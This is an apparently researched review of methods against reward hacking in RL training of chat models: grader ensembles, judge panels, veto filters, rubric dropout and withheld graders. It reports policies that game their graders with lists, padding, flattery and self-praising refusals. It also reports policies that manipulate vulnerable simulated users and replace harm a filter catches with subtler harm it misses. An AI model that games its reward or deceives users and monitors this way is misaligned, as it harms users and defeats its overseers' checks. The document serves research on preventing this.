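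They used the five graders in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy's weights stay fixed. The policy generates $n$ replies to a prompt, and the reply with the highest combined grader score is selected. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that the selected reply is one the graders overrate, so increasing $n$ has the same role as training for longer. The researchers used values of $n$ up to 12,500. The second was to train the policy for 3,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights a little at a time.

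In best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overfitting, but the mean overfit when the researchers flipped some of the labels. All three rules still outperformed the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%).

The late decline was harder to remove in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the reference score. In these runs, then, using several graders still required a KL penalty, but a much smaller one.

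Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five graders disagreed. With flipped labels and the plain mean, the variance of their scores grew about two and a half times during training, which suggests that the policy was moving towards replies that some graders badly overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Four graders did noticeably better than three in most cases, but a fifth added little.

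The flipped labels were random, though, so the results probably overstate how well the method would work with human labels. Random errors give the graders no consistent preference to learn. Human annotators make systematic errors, such as favouring a longer answer because it looks more thorough, and every grader trained on their choices can learn the same bias.

### Why graders make the same mistakes

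Eisenstein and colleagues worked with human choices and reached a less hopeful conclusion. To find out where the differences between graders come from, they pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. Of the three tasks, the closest to everyday support was continuing a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant.

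The 25 reward models had similar accuracy in predicting new human choices from that task. The largest ones averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But they often disagreed about which reply was best. When two of them each selected the best of 16 replies, they agreed on 55% of prompts if they shared their pretraining and on 44% if they didn't.

The scores also showed that graders with the same pretraining share part of the exaggeration. When one of these graders picked the best of 32 replies, it gave its choices an average score of 2.29. Other graders with the same pretraining gave them 2.10, and graders with different pretraining gave them 1.96.

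The researchers attribute this to *underspecification*. Human choices determine the scores only for replies that resemble those in the preference data. For an unusual reply, the score depends on what the grader learned in pretraining, which changes little when the grader is fine-tuned again with another seed. A policy drifts towards unusual replies as training continues, so it ends up producing those on which graders with the same pretraining are most likely to err together. The reward models' rankings did grow further apart during reinforcement learning, and agreement was lowest between models with different pretraining.

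The next table shows the effect of combining five graders. It gives the reference score of policies trained on helpful dialogue with the smallest graders, whose scores the researchers averaged. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further from its starting point and exploit the graders more.

| Training grader | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
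| Five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Because these are separate runs, the recovered share is calculated using the single grader's best KL weight instead of its peak. At the lowest weight, five graders with the same pretraining recovered 22% of the loss, while five with different pretraining recovered 88%. Policies trained against the second group also scored 1.75 at the middle weight, higher than the single grader's policies at any setting. Larger graders narrowed the gap. With 770 million parameters, policies trained against either group of five scored higher at the lowest weight than at the middle one, while those trained against the single grader still scored lower.

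The reference grader in these runs was a larger reward model trained on the same human choices, so it may have shared some of the training graders' errors. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those choices, they found more overfitting in the reinforcement learning runs.

In best-of-64 sampling for summaries, those chosen by the plain mean of five separately pretrained graders beat the untuned policy's on 90.0% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for five graders that shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single grader. The rule for combining scores made little difference in this setting, with the minimum and the variance penalty doing slightly worse than the mean. This differs from the result with flipped labels, plausibly because cautious rules help mainly when one grader's errors are large and erratic.

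Policies still learned some tricks however the graders were combined. In the dialogue data, about 8% of replies contained a list, and people preferred those replies about as often as others. After reinforcement learning against five separately pretrained graders, about 50% of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, they instead became short and left out numbers, since making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. In each case, training a policy on a single grader produced the same change for most or all of the graders.

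Eisenstein and colleagues point to a general limit of using several graders. The graders disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but far from that data they may all extrapolate in the same direction, and their agreement then looks like certainty. In a supportive conversation, they seem most likely to share a preference for warm phrases and reassurance, though the experiment didn't test that.

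Few developers can afford to pretrain five models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs that have followed. In one, the reward models share a network and differ only in several small output layers, so a single pass yields all the scores. Another gives each grader its own set of small add-on weights, known as LoRA, and was found to be more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. A third averages the weights of several reward models into one, so grading takes a single call. All three save money by sharing more of the network, but the pretraining experiment suggests that they also give up most of the diversity that made using several graders effective.

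### Panels of language-model judges

Judges from different companies learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them for similar purposes. Adding one takes only an extra call, but it provides less variety than it seems to. The self-praising refusals that Liu and colleagues found, for instance, worked on GPT-4.1 as well as on the model whose judgments had shaped the training graders. Both models come from OpenAI, though, so this is weaker evidence about judges from different companies.

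Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Echo-N1*, a report on a companion chatbot. To reward replies that sound human, they asked a frontier model whether each reply came from a person or a machine. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They collected replies like these, which people recognise easily, and gave them to three frontier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12.5% of them correctly, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%.

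Given these figures, a majority vote of the three judges could have been right on at most 36% of the replies, because it needs two correct verdicts on the same reply. Taking the minimum score needs only one correct verdict to withhold the reward, but all three judges would still have been wrong on at least 27% of the replies. That lower bound assumes the best case, in which no two judges are ever right about the same reply. If their errors were independent, all three would have been wrong on 43%.

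The test may be small, since a set of 96 replies could produce all three percentages. The same three models also scored only between 42% and 51% on the ordinary test set, so they could hardly do the task before anyone tried to fool them. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a shared inability than of a shared loophole. Sounding human also differs from helping. Still, a developer who had added two more frontier judges to this reward would have paid for three calls per reply and gained little protection.

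Zhang and colleagues trained their own judges instead. One was given only the reply and detected 90.6% of the difficult cases, while another was also given the conversation and detected just 31.3%. But the policy badly exploited the judge without context by writing natural-sounding replies that made no sense in the conversation, and only the judge with context was usable for training. Accuracy on known tricks is therefore a poor guide to which grader to add, because a policy can learn tricks that the test set doesn't contain.

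### Graders with different roles

Graders can also be designed to score different qualities. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases such a reward on the *empathy cycle*, a model from counselling psychology. In this model, a supporter understands what the other person is going through and then expresses that understanding, and the cycle is complete only when the other person feels understood.

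The policy writes an analysis of the person's situation before it writes the reply. One judge scores the analysis for *resonation*, meaning how accurately it captures the person's feelings, their causes and any unspoken needs. A second judge scores the reply for *expression*, and a third takes the person's side and scores *reception*, or how much better the reply would make them feel. A fourth judge, the *bystander*, ignores empathy and looks for repetition, flattery, errors and padding. The judges use five-point scales, which the researchers convert to a range from 0 to 1. The reward is

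$$r = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} \;-\; 0.5\,(1 - r_{\text{bys}})$$

In an invented example, a gushing reply based on a poor analysis scores 0.25 for resonation, 1.0 for expression and 0.75 for reception, while a plainer reply scores 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. The ordinary mean is 0.67 for both, but the harmonic mean is 0.47 for the gushing reply and 0.64 for the plainer one. If the bystander gives the gushing reply 0.5 and the plainer one 0.75, their final rewards are 0.22 and 0.52.

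Here a low score means that the reply lacks something, not that another grader is mistaken. The harmonic mean stops the policy from making up for a low score with high scores elsewhere, as a weighted sum would allow. The bystander also covers some faults that an empathy rubric would leave out. The design does less about misreadings, since all four judges are GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as the weak grader in their medical runs.

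The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 single messages from a public collection of empathetic dialogues. They tested it on EQ-Bench3, where a language model rates emotional intelligence in difficult social situations. The overall score runs to 100 and the individual qualities to 20. The untrained model scored 60.1 overall, a policy trained with a general-purpose reward model 62.3, and the policy with all four judges 66.6. They then removed one judge at a time:

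| Judges | Overall | Depth of insight | Warmth | Practical emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 66.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Without resonation | 62.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| Without expression | 66.2 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Without reception | 65.6 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Without bystander | 64.9 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

The resonation judge accounts for most of the gain, even though its input doesn't include the reply. Removing the expression judge would cause almost no loss and reduce the number of calls by a quarter.

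The last row is the most relevant to overfitting. Without the bystander, the policy became warmer but worse at combining sympathy with practical help. The researchers say replies from runs with a weak or absent bystander were ingratiating and didn't solve the person's problem. The bystander's scores fell during those runs while the empathy judges' scores rose. The bystander's exact weight seems unimportant, since weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 gave overall scores of 66.2, 66.6 and 66.4. Differences of a few tenths mean little here, because the paper reports the same setting's practical score as 13.4 in one place and 13.2 in another.

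These are end scores, and without a reference curve we can't tell whether any of the runs passed a peak, so we can't calculate a recovered share. The evidence supports using a judge that checks for flattery and padding, but it doesn't show how much the combination rule contributed, because the ablations didn't replace the harmonic mean with an ordinary one.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also asked 68 people to choose between replies to written scenarios. On the EQ-Bench3 scenarios, participants found the new policy more empathetic than the one trained with the general-purpose reward model in 66.7% of comparisons. On dialogues like those used in training, they were split exactly evenly on empathy, though 61.1% thought the new policy handled the situation better. These human judgments are stronger evidence than a model's score, but they cover single replies to somebody else's problem and don't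 measure a user's wellbeing over weeks.

Using four judges instead of one adds three calls per rollout, which would mean 307,200 extra calls in a run the size of the counselling experiment. The researchers kept their own bill below $30 per run by using a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, and only 3,000 prompts.

*Echo-N1* also uses separate judges, one for empathy and one for sounding human, and adds their scores. The empathy judge is trained with reinforcement learning to compare two replies, write out its reasoning and pick the more empathetic one. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then multiplied that by a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. A correct choice with reasoning scored 0.5 would earn a reward of 0.5, and a wrong choice earns nothing however good the reasoning looks.

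To test the reasoning term, the researchers trained a version of the judge that was rewarded only for the outcome. Its reward rose quickly and levelled off, and then its accuracy on held-out comparisons got worse. With the reasoning term, accuracy kept improving. After reading the outputs, the researchers concluded that the outcome-only version relied on stylistic quirks and fragile logic. They show the comparison in a graph but give no figures for the size of the effect. The held-out comparisons measure the judge's accuracy, so the result appears to concern the judge and not the chatbot. It shows that a grader trained by reinforcement learning can also overfit its reward, which makes such a grader a less certain remedy for an overfitting policy.

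### A second judge with a veto

A veto keeps the original reward and adds a judge that only blocks bad conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users who gave replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One of the four settings resembled therapy. Some users approved of replies that were bad for them, and the policy learned to produce such replies within a few rounds of training.

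The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed those it considered harmful before the next round. This takes one extra call per conversation. They tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm scale, where they removed any conversation scoring above 2. In a fourth version, they kept the removed conversations as examples of what not to do.

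The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly best, and combining them didn't add their benefits together. In some settings the filter backfired, and the policy replaced harmful behaviour that the judge detected with a subtler kind that it missed. The clearest case came from a setting where the assistant handled bookings, not the therapy setting.

In the therapy setting, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations and removed many, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. If users' approval rises with the harm, the best-rated conversations that survive are those just below the threshold, and each round of training moves the policy towards them. Removing conversations also gives the policy no training signal against the blocked replies, whereas a veto that sets their reward to zero in a method such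 as GRPO would make them less likely whenever other replies in the group score higher. The version with negative examples came closer to such a veto, but it didn't solve the problem either.

Having the second judge read only a sample of conversations could save money, but it might miss harmful behaviour that targets a small group of users. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would then contain about two in which the problem could appear.

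## Rotating the rubric during training

Adding graders requires more calls, and each grader still checks the same criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion is rewarded every time. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, which keeps a single cheap grader and varies the criteria that count toward the reward. Each training step leaves a new random 30 to 50% of a prompt's criteria out of the reward. The name comes from neural dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a network during training so that the network can't come to depend on any one of them.

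### One mask for every reply

Let $m_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ counts at the current step and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then the usual weighted share, calculated over the criteria that remain:

$$R_m(x,y) = \frac{m_1 w_1 s_1(x,y) + \dots + m_K w_K s_K(x,y)}{m_1 w_1 + \dots + m_K w_K}$$

The grader still checks the whole rubric in one call. Masking happens afterwards, when the reward is calculated, and always leaves at least three criteria. The method therefore needs no extra calls or training, only a one-line change to the reward function, and the developer can still log the full-rubric score at every step.

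All replies to a prompt must share the same mask, because GRPO learns by comparing them. Suppose the policy writes the same reply twice. If one copy is graded on three criteria that it meets, it scores 1.0. If the other is graded on one that it meets and two that it misses, it scores 0.33. The update would then encourage the first copy and discourage the second, although they are identical. Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing the mask's random seed from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so all 16 replies to a prompt get the same mask.

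A shared mask also gives every reply in the group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. (In the variant without that division, which Baldo and colleagues used, the denominator would still scale the update.)

### Which replies get a noisier signal

Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for reply $i$, minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. Leaving out the shared denominator and the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of reply $i$ under a mask is

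$$u_i(m) = \sum_k m_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$$

If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then $m_k$ has mean $1-f$ and variance $f(1-f)$. Means add up, and so do the variances of independent terms, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_{k,i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_{k,i}^2$$

The mean is the full-rubric advantage multiplied by $1-f$. That factor is the same for every reply, so on average dropout doesn't favour good replies over bad ones. Dropout affects replies differently only through the variance, which squares each term, so one large contribution produces more noise than several small ones with the same total.

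In an invented example, a woman who is up every night with her mother receives four replies. A grader checks them against five criteria, each with a weight of 1, and the first two criteria are nearly identical. One reply is a stock phrase ("I'm here for you"), one offers to work out a rota, one asks about her week and suggests respite care, and the last sides with her sister.

| Criterion | Stock phrase | Rota | Respite care | Sister | $\delta$, stock phrase | $\delta$, rota |
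|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges her exhaustion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2. Responds warmly to her feelings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3. Leaves the decision to her | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 4. Helps with the nights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 5. Asks about her situation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

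The stock phrase and the rota have the same reward and the same advantage under the full rubric. With $f = 0.4$, both have a mean of 0.45, but the standard deviation is 0.64 for the stock phrase and 0.41 for the rota, because their squared terms add up to 1.69 and 0.69. If only the first three criteria count, the stock phrase gets +1.75 and the rota gets −0.25. If only the last three count, the stock phrase gets −0.75 and the rota gets +1.25.

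Yang and colleagues argue that a noisy signal slows learning, so the policy should learn tricks that exploit a single criterion more slowly than it learns broad improvements. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, partly because computing the real advantage also involves dividing by a standard deviation that changes with the mask.

The same arithmetic applies to honest replies. If only one reply in the group notices that the user has hinted at suicide, its advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, so its signal is among the noisiest. Yang and colleagues suggest setting the dropout rate to zero for criteria that must always count, but they didn't test this. It seems worth doing from the start for a wellbeing rubric.

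### Dropping near-duplicates together

In the example, warmth goes unrewarded only when criteria 1 and 2 both drop out. If $r$ criteria express the same requirement, it disappears with probability $f^r$ when they drop out independently and $f$ when they always drop out together. With $f = 0.4$ and two criteria, those probabilities are 16% and 40%. The gap is wider under Yang and colleagues' method, which drops a fixed number of criteria. A rubric of five can lose at most two, and only one of the ten possible pairs contains both warm criteria, so dropping criteria individually would remove warmth only 10% of the time.

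*Block dropout* treats such near-duplicates as one unit. This also raises the noise where it matters, because the two contributions are summed before being squared. The stock phrase's standard deviation rises from 0.64 to 0.82, but the rota's only from 0.41 to 0.44.

Yang and colleagues form the blocks once, before training. A small language model turns each criterion into a vector, and criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62 go into the same block. In a medical rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood joint injury, one block contains three criteria that all require the reply to explain that the injury becomes rare after about age five, and one also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". The researchers chose the threshold by judgement and didn't tune it.

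Real rubrics contain a lot of this repetition. When Yang and colleagues applied 50% masks to logged science verdicts, independent dropout removed only about 20% of the variation in reward among replies to the same prompt, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. They estimate that block dropout removes about 30%. Both figures come from only eight prompts.

### Results on medical and science prompts

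In the experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained for 600 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, the reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to test prompts using rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, and the science test was ResearchQA. In the next table, the late score is the largest model's average over steps 400 to 600.

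| Run | Medical peak | Medical late | Recovered share | Science peak | Science late | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | – | 67.5 | 50.4 | – |
| 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 33% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 37% |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 63% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 41% |

The peaks with and without dropout are almost identical on medical prompts and differ by about two points on science prompts. Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. On science prompts, the plain run fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the run with 50% dropout still fell 16.4. Stopping the plain run at its peak would have given a policy about ten points better on science than the late average with dropout.

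Block dropout did somewhat better, adding 0.8 points to the late medical score and 1.5 to the late science score, so its recovered shares were about 90% and 50%.

Slower learning doesn't explain the gain. The full-rubric reward on training prompts was nearly the same with and without dropout (97.6 against 98.0 in medicine, and 95.7 against 94.8 in science). Yang and colleagues also extended the plain run and the 50% run from about 1.3 passes through the training data to two, and the gap persisted. At equal levels of overclaim, the dropout run's medical score was 0.2 to 2.5 points higher.

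Late in training, the plain policy's replies were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all its replies to science prompts hit the length limit. With 50% dropout, the policy held up best on demanding criteria. At step 600, it passed 55.9% of the criteria that require comparisons, against 41.9% without dropout. In medicine, the largest gain was in taking the user's context into account, from 31.3% to 44.0%, while communication barely changed. Attention to context is the part of HealthBench closest to good everyday support, but the 4-billion-parameter model barely improved on it, from 34.0% to 34.5%.

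Dropout left most of the false credit in place. In the 8-billion-parameter model, overclaim fell from 40.4% to 37.2% of criteria in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Dropout makes each of the grader's mistakes count less often but doesn't correct them.

### How much of the gain could be chance

Yang and colleagues repeated only one comparison, the medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter model at 50% dropout. The late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The recovered share was 64% in the first run and −2% in the second. The two runs differ by 3.1 points, more than the medical gain at 8 billion parameters, so the 63% in the table is very uncertain.

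The same problem affects block dropout in that setting. The reported advantage of 2.8 points comes from comparing only the later run of each kind. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces it to about 0.9 points.

The science results are more convincing. Both dropout rates raised the late score at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. In medicine, the change ranged from zero to 3.0 points in the main runs. That consistency suggests a real effect, though probably a small one in medicine.

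There is less support for any particular dropout rate. In the medical runs with the largest model, the late scores at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% dropout were 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7. Only the 60% run finished below the plain run's 28.2. That run ended early, so its average covers only steps 400 to 540 and is probably too high if the score was still declining. Yang and colleagues had expected a failure at this level because the few remaining criteria no longer cover every aspect of quality. The noise argument can't explain why 60% did worse than 40%, since $f(1-f)$ is 0.24 at both. But the half-point deficit is too small to place the limit at 60%, given the spread between repeat runs.

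These rubrics were also long, averaging about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. Dropping half of 30 criteria usually leaves at least one for each major aspect of a good answer. A wellbeing rubric with five or six criteria could lose its only criterion on the user's autonomy at many training steps, so the safe dropout rate may be lower for such a rubric.

### A second test that includes chat

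Another group has since compared dropout with its own method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), on subjects that included ordinary chat. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (October 2026), Xia, Xu and Shi trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader. They measured chat quality by win rate on Arena-Hard and used 1,000 HealthBench prompts for medicine.

| Reward | Chat peak | Chat late | HealthBench peak | HealthBench late |
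|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 70.8 | 67.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| 30% dropout | 72.4 | 68.7 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| 50% dropout | 72.7 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 55.3 |
| FRDA | 74.3 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 55.7 |

Dropout at 50% recovered 63% of the late loss on chat and 108% on HealthBench, though the loss on HealthBench was only about 1.5 points. It also raised the late scores on both science tests. Peak scores rose by about two points in chat and medicine, whereas they had hardly risen in the earlier experiments. On chat, the late score with dropout was still below the plain run's best checkpoint.

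These chat results are the closest available to everyday conversation, but they are still far from measuring wellbeing. Arena-Hard measures whether a model judge prefers a single answer, and Liu and colleagues' self-praising refusals had already fooled such a judge.

FRDA addresses uneven improvement across kinds of criteria, which random dropout doesn't. Xia and colleagues sorted the chat criteria into five kinds, including factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each kind through training. The total score kept rising, but communication style stagnated and scores on conciseness criteria steadily fell. The policy was improving on the kinds with the most weight at the expense of one with little weight. Dropout can't change this on average, because each criterion keeps its share of the weight in the expected advantage.

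FRDA scores each kind separately, standardises those scores within the group of replies, and averages them with equal weight. A reply has to beat the others on several kinds to earn a high advantage. The late chat score rose to 72.5, above the plain run's peak, and replies at step 600 were 13% shorter. The higher score depended on the standardisation. When Xia and colleagues averaged the raw scores equally instead, the late chat score was 64.8, below the plain rubric's.

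Neither method fixes omissions from the rubric. Dropout only removes criteria temporarily and can't add one that nobody wrote. Xia and colleagues tried to fill such omissions by adding the score of a general-purpose reward model, after subtracting the part that the rubric scores already explained. This raised the late chat score to 79.6, compared with 77.1 for the reward model alone. However, the reward model was trained on preferences, which Arena-Hard also measures, so the test suits the reward model unusually well. Adding the reward model's score could also reward flattery.

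### Concentrating the reward instead

Dropout spreads the training pressure over many criteria. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead concentrate it with a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that only some of the current group of replies meet. They observe that a criterion met by all the replies or none can't help GRPO tell them apart, however important it is. According to the pseudocode in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the extra weight depends on $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of replies that meet the criterion. This value is highest when half of them do.

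Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R beat the plain rubric reward in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. They compared the two on average rubric reward and on the share of prompts where a reply met every required criterion. Both measures reflect how well the policy satisfies its rubric, so they can rise while the policy overfits.

Yang and colleagues tested POW3R in their medical setting. Its late reference score was 27.0, below the plain run's 28.2, and it trailed that run at every checkpoint compared. It also had the highest overclaim of any run, at 42.2%. Their explanation is that a newly discovered trick appears in some replies and not others, so scores on the criterion it exploits vary within the group, and POW3R gives that criterion more weight.

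The explanation is plausible, but the test was a single run of a simplified version of POW3R. The training rubrics had no category labels, which disabled POW3R's balancing across categories, and the researchers recalculated the weights at every step without the original's smoothing. The 1.2-point deficit is also well within the spread between their repeat runs. The dropout paper's co-authors do include Utkarsh Tyagi, the first author of the POW3R paper, so the team had someone who knew the original method well. The result gives some reason not to use this kind of reweighting against overfitting, but it doesn't refute the claim that POW3R speeds up learning.

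### Rotating the judge's instructions

A developer can also keep the criteria fixed and vary the wording of the judge's instructions. Constitutional AI, which trains a reward model on the preferences of a model guided by written principles, offers a precedent. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes drawing one principle at random for each comparison, in the expectation that this would make the reward model more robust. That method changes the judge's criteria as well as the wording.

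Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a software library that rotates judge prompts, picking one at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. They intend the judge mainly for evaluation, and their experiments don't test whether rotation reduces gaming, so its benefit during training appears to be unmeasured.

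Rotation needs no extra calls, but it can add noise to the rewards. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 judges on pairs of instructions that differed in wording but asked for the same thing. Rewording made each judge's verdicts less consistent on all four tasks, beyond the variation from repeating an identical prompt. If each reply in a group were graded with a different wording, some of the differences in reward would come from the wording alone. The developer would need to draw one wording per group, for the same reason that dropout needs one mask. The library's description implies a fresh draw for each separately graded reply, which would not keep the wording the same within a group.

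Rewording the rubric may also leave a judge's blind spots in place. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the conversation and the reply the same. A judge that followed the criteria should have changed its verdict every time. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect. But if a judge often gives the same verdict on opposite criteria, paraphrasing its instructions is unlikely to stop it from rewarding the same hollow phrase.

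## Keeping a grader out of training as a check

Criteria that dropout removes at one step return at a later one, so they still shape the policy. A developer can instead keep some criteria, or a whole grader, out of the reward for the entire run and use them only to measure the policy. People call such a rubric "withheld", but they also use the word when a rubric's text is only hidden from the policy, which protects much less against overfitting.

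### Hiding the text or keeping the score out of the reward

In the medical and science runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, only the grader received the rubric, so all the exploitation happened while the policy had just the user's message as input. The policy can still learn what the rubric rewards by trial, through the scores. Suppose it writes 16 replies to the woman who is up every night with her mother, and the replies containing "I'm here for you" score 0.3 higher on average. The update then makes that phrase more likely.

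Hiding the criteria from a policy slows its progress. When the untrained model had the criteria in its instructions, the reference panel scored it 0.75 out of 1 in medicine, well above any score the weak-grader run reached without them. But the policy still learns the grader's mistakes during training.

If a rubric's scores never enter the reward, no update depends on them, and they remain an independent measurement. How independent they are depends on what else the check shares with the training reward:

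| Kept out of training | Still shared | What the check showed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Grader and kind of rubric | The score kept rising while the panel's levelled off (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
| Prompts and criteria | Grader | The score climbed to 72% while the reference grader's fell (Yang and colleagues) |
| Prompts and grader | Kind of rubric | The score levelled off, but flaws that the rubric omits didn't count (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
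| Prompts, criteria and grader | None of these | The score peaked at 31% near step 240, then fell (Yang and colleagues) |

Withholding criteria from training did not reveal the overfitting when the grader stayed the same. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench-Hard were not used in training, but GPT-4o-mini was as easy to fool on them as on the training rubrics. A developer who wrote a new rubric but kept the same grader would have seen scores improve steadily throughout the decline.

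A separate grader with separate criteria still reads only the transcript, so the follow-up questionnaires that Anderson and colleagues propose would be a more independent check.

### Acting on the check

The simplest use of a held-out grader is to decide when to stop training. Suppose a developer had used one to grade the medical run of Yang and colleagues every 20 steps, and stopped after three consecutive scores below the best one. If the score declined smoothly after its peak, training would end at step 300 instead of step 600, and the developer would restore the checkpoint from step 240. Since the dropout runs reached about the same peak score as the plain run, dropout would add little for a developer who stops in time.

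A developer can also finish the run and then choose the checkpoint with the highest score, which avoids stopping at a temporary dip but requires the full training time. That checkpoint is not always the safest. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it was the policy that praised its own refusals, so somebody needs to read a sample of the chosen checkpoint's replies.

Finally, the developer can respond to a falling score by changing the reward and continuing from a saved checkpoint. This use leaks the most information. If the developer looks up which withheld criteria the policy scored worse on and adds them to the training rubric, those criteria are no longer withheld, and the check needs new ones.

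### How repeated selection weakens the check

Even if the withheld score never enters the reward, the developer's choices depend on it. Suppose 30 checkpoints are equally good, each with a true score of 50 on the withheld rubric. The developer grades each one on 300 prompts, and scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 35. Each checkpoint's average then has a standard error of $35/\sqrt{300} \approx 2.0$ points. For 30 independent, normally distributed readings, the expected maximum is

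$$50 + 2.04 \times 2.0 \approx 54.1$$

The best checkpoint's score is four points too high, and grading it again on new prompts would give 50 on average. With 1,000 prompts per checkpoint, the overestimate would fall to about 2.3 points. It would also be smaller if every checkpoint answered the same prompts, because an easy set would then raise all the scores together.

In this example, the only harm from the choice is the false improvement. Selection lowers quality when the withheld grader overrates some checkpoints more than others. Suppose one policy has a true quality of 50 and another 48, but the second has a habit that earns it four undeserved points from the withheld grader. The developer will usually pick the second policy, even though it is worse. Someone who tries many rubric wordings and training settings, and always keeps whichever scores best on the withheld grader, is slowly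 optimising against it by hand.

Using a withheld grader to choose between checkpoints creates much weaker pressure to overfit it than training against it would. Choosing one of 30 checkpoints passes on at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits of information from the grader, whereas a training run can involve a million gradings. But the pressure accumulates as more choices are made over a project. The usual precaution is to split the withheld material in two, use one part to choose checkpoints, and use the other only once, for the final result.

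### Limiting what the check reveals

Statisticians face the same problem when they test one hypothesis after another on the same held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) places an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and those data. The analyst submits a measure that takes values between 0 and 1, and Thresholdout compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out average with noise added.

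The guarantee holds when the $n$ held-out examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of times the analyst has overfitted grows no faster than $n^2$. Checks that find no overfitting therefore have almost no effect on how many more can be run, but each check that detects overfitting counts toward a limit. Doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples that limit. These are only growth rates, so a developer with 300 prompts can't use them to work out how many checks are safe.

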